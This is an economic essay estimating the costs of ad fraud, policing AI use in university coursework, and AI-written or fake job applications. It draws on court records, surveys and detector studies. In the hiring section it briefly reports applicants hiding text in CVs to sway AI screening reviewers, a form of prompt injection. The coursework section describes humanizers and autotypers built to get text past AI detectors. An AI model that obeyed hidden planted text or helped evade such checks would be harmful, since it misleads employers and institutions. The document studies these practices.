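In two criminal cases, a vendor's estimate can be compared directly with the fraudsters' own records. In December 2016, the bot-detection company White Ops exposed a Russian operation it named Methbot and said it was stealing as much as $3 million to $5 million a day (White Ops, 2016). The operators had rented servers and programmed them to load video ads on fake pages. White Ops multiplied the number of fake views Methbot could produce by an assumed price of $13 per thousand, according to Krebs on Security. Prosecutors later obtained figures from the operators' control panel.

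| | White Ops' estimate | Operators' records for one day in October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake views a day | 200 to 400 million | 16 million |
| Revenue per thousand views | $13 | $3.50 |
| Revenue a day | $2.6 million to $5.2 million | $56,000 |

Part of the price gap is legitimate, because advertisers pay $13, while the operators received $3.50 after other companies took their fees. The gap in views is harder to justify, because even in a sales pitch that December, Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, offered only 20 to 50 million views a day.

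Prosecutors put advertisers' total payments at just over $7 million between September 2014 and December 2016. The technology chief of White Ops told Robertson (2018), in *Eight people charged with running a multimillion-dollar online ad scam*, that prosecutors count only what they can prove. The $7 million is therefore probably too low. But $56,000 on every day of the scheme would total about $46 million, which White Ops' lowest daily figure would reach in 18 days. In *United States v. Zhukov* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a loss of $7.6 million, which Google had calculated from payments for ads sent to Methbot's internet addresses, using a list of addresses from White Ops.

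The second operation, 3ve, loaded ads on hijacked home and office computers. Businesses paid it more than $29 million from December 2015 to October 2018, or about $28,000 a day. Google and White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) estimated that 3ve sent 3 billion to 12 billion ad requests a day at its peak, but warned that not every request leads to an advertiser being charged. Methbot had made about 28 requests for each fake view it sold. The $29 million is a minimum because the criminal charges covered only one of the three parts of 3ve that Google and White Ops described.

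Court records also limit how much of the stolen money the fraudsters could have used up. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* says Zhukov pocketed more than $4.8 million of the $7.6 million loss. That leaves at most $2.8 million, or 37%, for servers, leased internet addresses, programmers, partners and platform fees. The head of the hosting company said in a deposition that Zhukov paid $200,000 a month, according to the Miami Herald's *Records may reveal how Methbot virus allegedly helped swipe $36M*. At that rate, $2.8 million would cover only 14 months of the 27-month scheme, so either the monthly bill was smaller at first or Methbot took more than the court could establish. For 3ve, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* shows that more than half of the proven $29 million was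 still in banks.

Free entry should push fraudsters' costs up towards their takings, but these two operations kept far more profit than that implies. The two are a biased sample, though, because investigators pursue the successful schemes. A fraudster who never sells a fake view burns everything they spend. Across the whole trade, fraudsters may burn about half as much as they steal.

The owners of hijacked computers also pay for the extra electricity. 3ve had up to 700,000 of these computers active at once. If playing hidden video used an extra 20 watts on each, and electricity cost 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, their owners paid about $1.3 million a month at the peak, compared with the operators' average proven revenue of about $850,000 a month.

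### What verification misses

Advertisers pay companies such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) to keep their ads away from bots. In March 2025, Adalytics, which researches online advertising, reported that platforms had for years served ads to bots in data centres, including declared bots, which openly identify themselves. Many of these platforms had said publicly that they filtered bots before bidding, with help from HUMAN (formerly White Ops). In the sample, IAS labelled declared bots as human 17% of the time and undeclared bots 77% of the time, according to SEO Design Chicago's *Bot Traffic in Digital Advertising*.

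DoubleVerify called the report inaccurate and misleading, and disputed its suggestion that advertisers had paid for the fake views. AdExchanger's *The Ad Industry's Bot Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* also found it unclear whether advertisers had been charged. If they weren't, the fake views cost them nothing directly, though some had apparently bought filtering that did not work as expected. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics* describes one possible cause. The Trade Desk, a large demand-side platform, said in its menus that its filters screened out known bots in real time, but the menus buyers shared from two other platforms did not describe their filters that way.

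The miss rates allow a rough correction to the ANA's figure. If verification caught only 23% of bots, invalid traffic would take 0.9% of spending instead of 0.2%. For invalid traffic to take 20%, verification would have to miss 99 of every 100 bots. The sample may not represent the bots that fraudsters build to avoid detection, so the true share could be higher than 0.9%, but missed bots alone are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.2% and 20%.

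### Who has a reason to look?

An exchange or agency that takes a percentage of ad spending earns its fee on fake views as well as real ones. Removing the fake views cuts its income immediately, while the benefit goes mostly to advertisers. Leaving them in harms its reputation later, if anyone notices.

Suppose fakes would take $100 from advertisers if nobody checked, with $25 going to the platforms and $75 to the fraudster. If advertisers did the checking themselves, and a unit of checking cost as much as a unit of faking, the Tullock formula implies that 43% of the fakes would succeed and the two sides would spend $43 in total. Now suppose an exchange does the checking instead and has only $10 at stake, after subtracting the fees it would lose by blocking fakes. The success rate rises to 88%, and total spending falls to about $9. The detector's weaker incentive therefore increases the theft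 from advertisers by $45 and reduces the amount burned by $34.

Cheaper AI pushes this contest further in the same direction. Methbot's programmers worked for about a year on making mouse movements look natural. AI agents that operate a browser could make that much easier. If faking costs half as much, 94% of fakes get past the exchange and total spending falls to $5.

Advertisers also have little reason to investigate, because fraudsters spread the losses. Hundreds of brands and agencies together lost $7 million to Methbot. If there were 200 of them, each lost an average of $35,000 over more than two years, less than a serious investigation costs.

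Verification companies have mixed incentives. They charge by the number of ads they check, and a company that misses bots loses customers only if somebody finds out. Some of their income also comes from sellers of advertising, who provided $18.1 million of DoubleVerify's $188.6 million in revenue for the third quarter of 2025 (Daily Research News, *Revenue Growth and Strong Profit for DoubleVerify*, 2025).

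Better information seems to help, since advertisers who can see where their money goes have an obvious reason to move it away from made-for-advertising sites. These sites took 15% of spending in the ANA's 2023 study and a median of 0.8% two years later. The studies covered different groups of advertisers, so the true fall may have been smaller.

### Adding up the resources

The firmest figures on the detectors' side come from company accounts. DoubleVerify (2026) reported revenue of $748.3 million for 2025 and a profit of $50.7 million. The profit is a transfer, so the company used up about $700 million worth of labour, computing and other resources. IAS had revenue of about $530 million in 2024. Together, the two companies' costs are roughly $1.2 billion a year. That total includes work unrelated to fraud, such as checking whether ads are visible or appear beside offensive material.

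Spending on checking is still rising. Rijo (2026), in *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*, reports that DoubleVerify's revenue grew 9% in the third quarter of 2026 although advertisers paid 2% less per thousand ads measured, so the company must have sold more checks. Nielsen completed its purchase of DoubleVerify on 30 November 2026, which will probably make such figures harder to get.

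Estimating the other costs requires assumptions. The ANA has more than 1,600 member companies. If each employs one person full time on ad fraud at $125,000 a year, the total is about $200 million a year. Filters also reject some legitimate websites. Advertisers then spend the money elsewhere, so most of what a rejected site loses is a transfer to other sites. The waste is the difference in value between the two placements. If filters wrongly reject 1% of spending and the replacement placements are worth 30% less, the loss is $300 million for every $100 billion spent.

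The table combines these figures for $100 billion of advertising, assuming that fraudsters use up half of what they steal and that a third of the verification companies' costs relate to fraud.

| Item | Fraud takes 0.2% | Fraud takes 1% | Fraud takes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money stolen (a transfer, not in the total) | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Fraudsters' resources | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
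| Verification companies | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Advertisers' staff | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Honest sites wrongly rejected | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Resources used up | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Externality ratio | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The ANA's data and the miss rates in Adalytics' sample fit the first two columns best, at least for large advertisers. In those columns, resources worth 1% to 1.4% of ad spending are burned, mostly on defence. In the last column, the fraudsters' own spending is nearly all of the waste. The externality ratio is highest where fraud is rarest, partly because the filters work, but even there it is far below Rao and Reiley's figure of 100 for spam.

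### Pages and visitors made by AI

AI slop adds little to this count, because writing the pages costs almost nothing and the advertisers' payments are transfers. The larger loss is readers' time. A page with ten ads, at the ANA's average price of $4.42 per thousand ad views, brings in 4.4 cents, of which the site keeps about 3.3 cents after fees. Ten seconds of a reader's time at $25 an hour is worth 6.9 cents, so a page that is useless to the reader destroys about twice as much value as its owner earns. Some readers find what they want on such pages, so their loss is smaller or zero.

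AI programs that visit websites can cost advertisers money even when nobody intends fraud. DoubleVerify (2025) found that invalid traffic from bots that do not try to hide rose 86% in the second half of 2024, and linked 16% of it to legitimate AI tools such as OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects web pages. PPC Land's *Ad fraud drops 41% in North America, 45% in EMEA* reports that AI bots made 15% of the clicks in campaigns without protection. At that rate, an advertiser who pays $1 per click pays about $1.18 per human click, and the extra 18 cents goes to websites and platforms.

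Some AI agents also browse for a particular person, for example to compare hotels. No human sees the ads they load, so an advertiser paying for attention gets nothing. But the agent may book a room, so a hotel that blocks it could lose a customer. Tests for whether a visitor is human, such as the background scoring that websites use in place of CAPTCHAs, don't show whether an agent is acting for a customer. If advertisers accept agents, fraudsters can present their bots as agents, and verification companies will have to check whom each agent works for as well as whether it is a program.

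## What does policing AI use in coursework cost?

Advertisers mostly want to keep bots out, but universities have the harder task of separating permitted AI use from banned use, because almost every student now uses AI and many courses allow some of it. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025 and found that 94% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. Explaining concepts (61%) and summarising articles (49%) were common uses. A quarter had put AI-generated text in their work after editing it, and 12% had put it in unedited, up from 3% two years earlier.

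Students disagree about what counts as cheating. In the same survey, 23% thought it acceptable to hand in AI text after editing it, and 15% thought it acceptable without editing. Fortune (2025) reports that rules vary widely within the same school, and that students avoid asking about the rules because admitting to any AI use could mark them as cheats.

Surveys also depend on students admitting that they used AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detection software on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that required five essays and banned generative AI from 2023. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that the software classed as mostly AI-written. In the two previous years, applicants who did this submitted 2.3 such essays on average. If that average held in 2025, about 26% of all essays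 broke the ban. Applicants to one programme may not behave like enrolled students, but the figure roughly indicates what happens when a university bans AI and doesn't check.

The generators in this contest are students who use AI against the rules, and their prize is the time they save and the marks they gain. The university is the detector, and its prize is the loss it avoids by not awarding degrees for skills that graduates lack. Honest students are the bystanders. Unlike the useless letters in signalling theory, essays usually teach students something, so those who skip the work also miss the learning.

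### Contracts and caseloads

Detection software is cheap. Turnitin, which has long sold plagiarism checkers to universities, added AI detection in 2023. The California State University system pays $2.71 per student for the plagiarism checker alone and $3.12 with AI detection, according to The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts* (2025). The extra 41 cents per student came to $163,000 across the system in 2025, out of a total Turnitin bill of $1.1 million. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions to catch plagiarism and AI* (2025) traced more than $15 million in Turnitin purchases by 57 institutions, but that sum covers several years and includes many contracts that predate AI detection.

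Turnitin's customers enrol more than 71 million students worldwide. At 41 cents per student, AI detection for all of them would cost $29 million a year. Not every customer buys the feature, so actual spending is probably lower.

Staff time costs more than AI detection. *The financial impact of AI on institutions through breaches of academic integrity* (Khaleel, Harte and Borthwick Saddler, 2024) examined 2,075 misconduct cases and found that a case with an oral hearing takes 56 minutes of academics' time and 106 minutes of administrators' time. At Scottish university pay rates that is about £95, roughly what Cal State pays for AI detection for 300 students. Those hours are taken from other work even if, as a reader argued below the article, universities lose no money unless they hire extra staff.

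The £95 doesn't include appeals. Students in England and Wales can also complain to an independent body, the OIA, which expects universities to investigate fairly and make clear which uses of AI they allow. If one case in ten led to an appeal that took ten hours of staff time, the average case would take 3.7 hours instead of 2.7.

Khaleel and colleagues scale their figure of £95 per case up to £12.4 million a year for the UK, which implies about 130,000 misconduct cases of all kinds. The 131 universities that answered a 2025 Guardian survey reported about 7,000 cases of students caught cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students. At £95 each, those cases cost about £670,000.

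Some of the recent growth in cases also has causes other than AI. Cases in Heriot-Watt University's online and overseas programmes rose from 323 in 2020/21 to 901 in 2021/22, before ChatGPT was released, and then to 952 the following year. Paraphrasing software already existed, and many courses had moved assessment online during the pandemic.

Caseloads also depend heavily on how hard a university looks for AI use. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 4 cases in 2023/24 and 14 in 2024/25. Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). ACU says those figures are substantially overstated. If they were right and each case took 2.7 hours,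 the cases would take 16,200 hours, or about ten full-time staff working for a year.

### How accurate is the software?

In a 2023 experiment described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025), seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Turnitin later reported that its own detector wrongly flagged non-native writers more often than native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

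The best commercial products now rarely flag human writing. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged virtually no application essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and they saw no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and a rival, Pangram, made no errors on 200 human texts. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would matter to a university that checks 100,000 essays a year.

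Free tools are much less reliable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available tools on manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100% across the tools. Editing by a human professional raised one tool's rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. Honest students who check their essays with a free tool may therefore worry about a flag that their university's software would not raise.

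Mixed authorship is a harder problem. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model rewrite 642 abstracts of academic papers in several ways. They then ran the results through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text so that detection software classifies it as human-written.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
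| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| 2023–25 abstracts polished by AI | 80% | 49% |
| 2023–25 abstracts written by AI from the article | 97% | 85% |
| All AI versions from 2023–25, after the humanizer | 3% | 4% |

The second row probably includes some abstracts that researchers wrote with AI, so it doesn't measure false positives. The third row matters most for students who are allowed to use AI to improve their English, since the software flags much of their work too. But the AI model had instructions to improve the prose and make it sound more human, so the rates for a simple grammar check could be lower.

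Humanizers seem to have become better at evading detectors. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, found that Pangram still caught nearly all AI text after a humanizer called StealthGPT had rewritten it, while GPTZero missed about half or more. A year later, Undetectable AI got more than 96% of AI text past both. Part of the change may come from differences in the humanizers and kinds of text the two studies used. Turnitin added a feature for spotting humanized text in 2025, according to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025). Humanizer sellers can respond quickly because public leaderboards test 11 to 14 humanizers against commercial detectors every month, according to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026). The same paper warns that a rewrite can change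 a number or drop a name while keeping the general meaning, so a student may avoid a flag and hand in false statements.

### Who pays for humanizers?

NBC News Clone's *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* reports that some humanizers are free and others cost around $20 a month. Turnitin lists 150, with subscriptions of up to $50. Joseph Thibault, the founder of the academic integrity software company Cursive, counted 33.9 million visits to the websites of 43 humanizers in one month. If each user visited five times that month and one user in twenty paid $20 a month, students would spend about $81 million a year, nearly three times the $29 million estimate for AI detection. Much of the $81 million would be a transfer to the sellers, since rewriting an essay takes little computing.

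For a student who cheats, a humanizer costs little compared with what the student could lose by getting caught. Suppose detection software would catch the student 80% of the time without a humanizer and 4% of the time with one. A $20 subscription is then worth buying if getting caught would cost the student more than about $26.

Some honest students also buy humanizers because they fear a false accusation, but this may not help them. The best detection software flags well under 2% of untouched human writing, but it flagged 3% to 4% of the humanized text in Karr and colleagues' test. That text was originally written by AI, so a humanized version of a student's own essay might be flagged less often. Humanizers also replace the student's own words with an AI's, which many universities forbid. Buying one makes more sense for a student whose natural style the software keeps flagging.

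Honest students protect themselves in other ways too. Some told The Markup and NBC that they add typos, simplify their prose or run each essay through several tools before submitting it. The writing assistant Grammarly has a tool called Authorship that records how a document was written. Students created as many as 5 million of these reports in a year and never submitted most of them. Cheats can counter such records with "autotypers", which enter AI text into a document keystroke by keystroke, as if a person were writing it. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes companies promoting autotypers to students on social media.

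### Ten thousand essays

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, and 30% of them break its rules on AI. Its detection software catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Correct flags = 10,000 × 30% × 80% = 2,400

False flags = 10,000 × 70% × 1% = 70

At three staff hours per flag, 2,470 flags take 7,410 hours, which cost about £260,000 at Khaleel and colleagues' pay rates. AI detection for 10,000 students would cost $4,100 at Cal State's price. The table shows the costs under different assumptions.

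| Change to the example | Correct flags | False flags | Staff hours | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 70 | 7,410 | 3% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.1% | 2,400 | 7 | 7,221 | 0.3% |
| Only 5% of essays break the rules | 400 | 95 | 1,485 | 19% |
| A fifth of honest essays have permitted AI polish, and the software flags half of those | 2,400 | 756 | 9,468 | 24% |
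| Half the cheats use a humanizer, and the software catches 4% of them | 1,260 | 70 | 3,990 | 5% |
| All the cheats use a humanizer | 120 | 70 | 570 | 37% |

Better software saves almost no staff time, because nearly all the hours go on students who did break the rules. Deterring students from breaking the rules does save time, but a much larger share of the accused are then innocent, so hearings that rely on the software will be wrong more often. In the last row, staff spend the fewest hours, 570, because the policing has failed and 2,880 of the 3,000 rule-breaking essays get through.

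Honest students lose time as well. If each of the 70 wrongly accused spends ten hours gathering evidence and attending meetings, they lose 700 hours. If students spend 15 minutes checking each of the 7,000 honest essays before submission because they fear being accused, they lose 1,750 hours, 2.5 times as many.

But counting hours misses the worst cases. One ACU nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, with her transcript marked "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs. She believes this is partly why she missed out on a position. In a survey described by Times Higher Education's *UK universities’ academic misconduct procedures are not fair*, 83% of respondents disagreed that university procedures reliably protect students who are wrongly accused. If each false accusation costs a student £5,000 in delayed earnings, 70 of them cost £350,000, more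 than the cost of all the staff time.

Few universities enforce their rules this thoroughly. At The Guardian's rate of 5.1 cases per 1,000 students, 10,000 students would produce 51 cases and about 150 hours of work, 2% of the total in the example. Most universities therefore spend little time on hearings and accept that most AI use will go unpunished. The larger loss is probably the learning that students skip, along with the time staff spend marking AI-written work. At 20 minutes each, marking the 3,000 essays that broke the rules takes 1,000 hours.

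### The cost of changing the assessment

Universities can also set work that AI can't easily do. In the UK survey, 65% of students said their assessment had changed a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier. The table shows the estimated extra staff time, assuming the 10,000 essays come from 100 courses with 100 students each.

| Change | Assumptions | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
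| Supervised exam | Two hours, one invigilator per 30 students, ten hours to write each exam | 1,700 |
| Short oral test for everyone | 15 minutes plus 5 for notes, one examiner | 3,300 |
| Long oral test for everyone | 30 minutes, two examiners | 10,000 |
| Short oral test for a random tenth | As above | 330 |
| Redesigned assignment | 30 hours per course, repeated every three years | 1,000 |

These figures leave out rooms, separate arrangements for disabled students and any marking time saved when an exam or oral test replaces the essay. Even so, most of the options take less time than the 7,410 hours of full enforcement. Long oral tests take more, and formal misconduct hearings take longer still. Khaleel and colleagues say a hearing usually lasts 30 minutes with at least four staff present. At that rate, questioning all 10,000 students would take 20,000 staff hours.

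Time that helps students learn counts as a useful by-product, not as waste. Revising for an exam makes students recall what they have studied, which helps them remember it. But exams don't teach them to research a question over several weeks or redraft an argument, so replacing every essay with an exam also loses some learning. In an oral test, the examiner can explain a mistake on the spot. If the long oral tests produce learning worth at least 26% of the staff time they take, they waste less than full enforcement does.

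Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Those who had both an AI tool and feedback from lecturers did best, while those who used the tool without feedback did worst but were the most confident. An assignment redesigned to include AI may therefore teach very little unless staff also spend time giving feedback, and the 1,000 hours in the table don't include that time.

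### Keeping the software or dropping it

ACU switched off Turnitin's AI detection in March 2025 and presented the decision as a pilot (ACU, 2025). According to Bergin, the university had known about problems with the software for more than a year. About a quarter of its misconduct referrals in 2024 were dismissed. The university says it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the software alone, but students disputed this to Bergin, and documents suggest that staff regularly relied on the software's report by itself. Other universities had different reasons for not using it. Cal Poly San Luis Obispo cancelled its Turnitin contract because too few staff used it to justify the price. Stanford never bought a licence, and tells its staff that such tools can erode students' trust.

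Supporters say the software is useful as long as nobody treats its score as a verdict. The Broward school district in Florida, which has more than 230,000 students, told NPR (2025) that it uses Turnitin to start conversations with students, not to grade them, and that the software saves teachers time. Turnitin says it would rather miss AI writing than accuse an honest student. At one American university, a student and an adviser talk before any formal investigation begins, according to the International Center for Academic Integrity. If each of the 2,470 flags in the example led to a half-hour conversation and only a quarter went on to a 2.7-hour hearing, staff would spend about 2,900 hours instead of 7,410.

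The best argument for keeping the software is that people do worse without it. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge whether essays were AI-written, and about half of them were. Of the essays that staff thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classed 32% as not AI-written. Some of those disagreements may be GPTZero's mistakes, but it had flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT. The programme never ran the software on its applications during the admissions process, yet each AI-written essay still lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points, probably because readers marked down work that looked like AI. An applicant rejected on such a suspicion never hears about it and can't appeal. ACU's students still complained of false accusations months after the university had switched the software off.

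## What do fake and AI-written job applications cost employers and applicants?

Employers act on the same kind of suspicion as admissions staff, but they read far more applications. Applicants are the generators, competing for a job, and the employer is the detector, trying to avoid a bad hire. Time spent applying counts as generator spending, even for honest applicants, and harm from a wrongful rejection counts as a bystander cost.

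### Help with writing, invented experience and false identities

Most applicants who use AI probably want help with writing. *AI-Generated CVs Are Slowing UK Hiring* (Gentle, 2026) quotes Melissa Sorenson, head of a trade association for background screeners, who thinks most of these candidates aren't trying to deceive anyone. When Robert Half, a staffing company, surveyed 1,000 UK professionals in June 2026, only 10% said they used no AI in any part of applying for a job, so an employer who rejected every applicant who used AI would reject almost everyone.

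Some applicants invent experience or try to trick the screening software. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 55% of 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland had seen applicants claim skills they lacked, and 25% had found hidden text in CVs meant to influence an AI reviewer. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, reports in *An AI Trust Crisis* that 41% of 1,200 American job seekers admitted to hiding such text and that 91% of American recruiters had spotted deception. The 91% includes any recruiter who caught even one dishonest applicant among thousands, so it is a poor measure of how many applicants lie.

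A smaller group applies under a false identity. The best-documented cases involve North Koreans who took remote IT jobs with American companies. In one of the largest, Christina Chapman of Arizona kept laptops that employers had sent to supposedly American staff, so that workers abroad could log in through them. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

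The $17 million comes to about $55,000 per company. Much of it was pay for work that was actually done, so it can't be counted as waste. The waste is the time companies spend replacing these workers and finding out what they copied, and the trouble caused to the 68 people.

According to an article reposted on the blog paserbyp, analysts at Gartner, a research and advisory firm, made a rough forecast that one in four job applicants could be fake by 2028. The analysts also recommended that companies buy more sophisticated software for verifying identity.

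### One advertisement

In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky (2026) reports that The Markup, a news organisation, received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising for an engineer. Most of the early ones seemed genuine, but Losowsky soon found the same phone numbers under different names. Many applicants explained why they wanted the job in almost the same four sentences, and one claimed to have built The Markup's own website.

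The Markup removed the advertisement from three job sites in less than a day, and far fewer suspicious applications came in. Honest engineers who relied on those sites could no longer find the job there. Scammers also copied the advertisement and sent job seekers fake technical tests with The Markup's logo, followed by a fake contract and a request for financial details.

Losowsky interviewed one suspicious candidate because a professional contact had worked with a person of that name and highly recommended him. The candidate said it was freezing that day in his North Carolina town, where the temperature was 82°F. The contact later looked at a screenshot and said it showed a different man.

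Gentle's article recommends that employers verify identity and work history earlier instead of trying to detect AI text. Checking only the work history would have made this impostor look more credible, because the history was real. The employer also has to check that the person on the call is the person named in the CV.

### What a tailored letter was worth

Even honest applications can make hiring worse when they are written with AI, if employers previously learned something from the writing. The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short tasks and workers reply with a price and a written proposal.

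Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the site. They used an AI model to score how well each proposal fitted the job advertisement, and click records to measure how long workers spent on each proposal. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a $26 lower price did, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. In that period, better-tailored proposals took more effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job.

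After AI writing tools spread, employers paid much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted which applicants would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

To estimate who gains and loses, Galdin and Silbert fitted a signalling model to the data from before AI. They then removed the proposals from the model, so that workers competed only on price and on visible facts such as their ratings.

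| Outcome when written proposals carry no information | Change |
|---|---|
| Hires from the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hires from the least able fifth of workers | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Hires per posted job | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Up by less than 1% |
| Combined gain | −1% |

Employers hire worse workers but pay them less, so they end up about as well off as before. Workers are worse off, even though writing no longer takes them any effort in the model. The combined gain to employers and workers falls by 1% after counting the time saved, so the proposals were worth slightly more than the effort of writing them, whereas in the basic signalling example all the writing was waste.

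*Signaling in the Age of AI*, by Cui, Dias and Ye, studies the AI tool's arrival in April 2023 in two other job categories on the site, using 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs over eight months. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without it. Using it improved tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations.

The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private contact from an employer to a bidder) fell by 52%, and by more among employers who had hired recently. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote their own letters got less credit for them, although some of those letters may have come from ChatGPT. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises past work, rose by 22%.

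That shift helps established workers more than newcomers, and employers may not learn much about ability from it. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers.

Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, while Galdin and Silbert's model predicts small declines in hiring and wages. These results are compatible because the model removes the whole signal, while the tool removed about half of it over only five months. Neither result transfers directly to ordinary jobs, where applicants rarely compete on price and a bad hire is harder to undo.

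### More applications for every hire

Employers outside such sites have had to read many more applications. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) analysed 109 million applications to companies that use Ashby, another seller of hiring software.

| Per hire | 2021 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 121 | 291 |
| People interviewed, business jobs | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| People interviewed, technical jobs | 11.6 | 17.6 |
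| Interview hours, business jobs | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Interview hours, technical jobs | 18.0 | 23.3 |

AI explains only part of the increase. Employers were hiring eagerly in 2021, which kept applications per hire low, and the ratio was already rising in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Changes in hiring alone can move the ratio quickly. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) covers 161.8 million applications to 9,473 companies in the United States. Between January and August 2026, applications stayed flat and hires rose 28%, so applications per hire fell from 249 to 199.

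### What employers say and what their records show

In a Robert Half survey of 500 UK hiring managers, 67% said that screening for AI material had lengthened hiring, and 23% cited a need for extra interviews or screening. Robert Half's American survey, *67% of HR leaders report AI-generated applications are slowing hiring* (2026), found the same percentage, and 20% of respondents reported delays of more than two weeks.

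In a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 57% had added another human interview and 52% were using interviews conducted by AI (Human Resources Director, *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge*, 2026).

Both companies sell a remedy. Robert Half's American press release recommends using staffing firms, and Greenhouse's chief executive used the survey to argue for offering every applicant an AI interview.

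Hiring records show less disruption. According to Perry, the median time to fill a first opening has been steady since 2023, at 56 days for business jobs and 76 for technical ones. SHRM (2026), an association of human resources professionals, collected data from more than 4,600 organisations and found that the median time to fill non-executive jobs had fallen from the previous year. Screening may well be taking longer while automatic scheduling and other software save time elsewhere.

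In Perry's data, people who got jobs spent the same time in interviews as people hired in 2021, about 2.4 hours for business jobs and 3.5 for technical ones. Total interview time rose because employers interviewed more people. Perry's figures stop in March 2026, so they would miss any interviews employers added later.

It is less clear how recruiters are coping. Perry finds that the average recruiter made 7.3 hires a quarter in early 2026, up from a low of 4.5 in 2023. Gem, a rival software company, reports in its *Benchmarks Report 2026* (2026) that hires per recruiter have fallen by 43% since 2021. The two companies have different customers, so their averages may not represent recruiters in general.

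### The cost of one hire

Perry's counts allow a rough cost estimate for one business job. The estimate assumes that staff time costs $50 an hour and applicants' time $25, that the employer spends two minutes on each application, and that an applicant takes 30 minutes to write one by hand or 10 minutes with AI. Each interview hour involves one interviewer and one applicant.

Reading = 291 applications × 2 minutes × $50 an hour = $485

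| Cost per hire | 2021 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading applications | $202 | $485 |
| Interviewers' time | $525 | $610 |
| Rejected applicants' writing time | $1,500 | $1,208 |
| Rejected applicants' interview time | $203 | $245 |
| Total | $2,430 | $2,548 |

The employer's cost rises by half, from $727 to $1,095. The total cost hardly changes, because applicants send 2.4 times as many applications but spend a third as long on each. The Tullock formula also predicts a nearly unchanged total for equal rivals, but here the result depends mostly on the assumed writing times, as the next table shows.

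| Change to the 2026 estimate | Employer | Rejected applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,095 | $1,453 | $2,548 |
| Applicants still spend 30 minutes on each application | $1,095 | $3,870 | $4,965 |
| Applicants use automated tools and spend one minute | $1,095 | $366 | $1,461 |
| Employer spends seven minutes on each application | $2,308 | $1,453 | $3,761 |
| Everyone interviewed has a 15-minute identity check | $1,241 | $1,520 | $2,761 |

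An employer could spend little more than seven minutes on each application. At 7.3 hires a quarter and 291 applications per hire, a recruiter receives about 2,100 applications in roughly 520 working hours. Spending half of those hours on applications would allow just over seven minutes for each. The true figure may be far below two minutes, because software now does much of the sorting.

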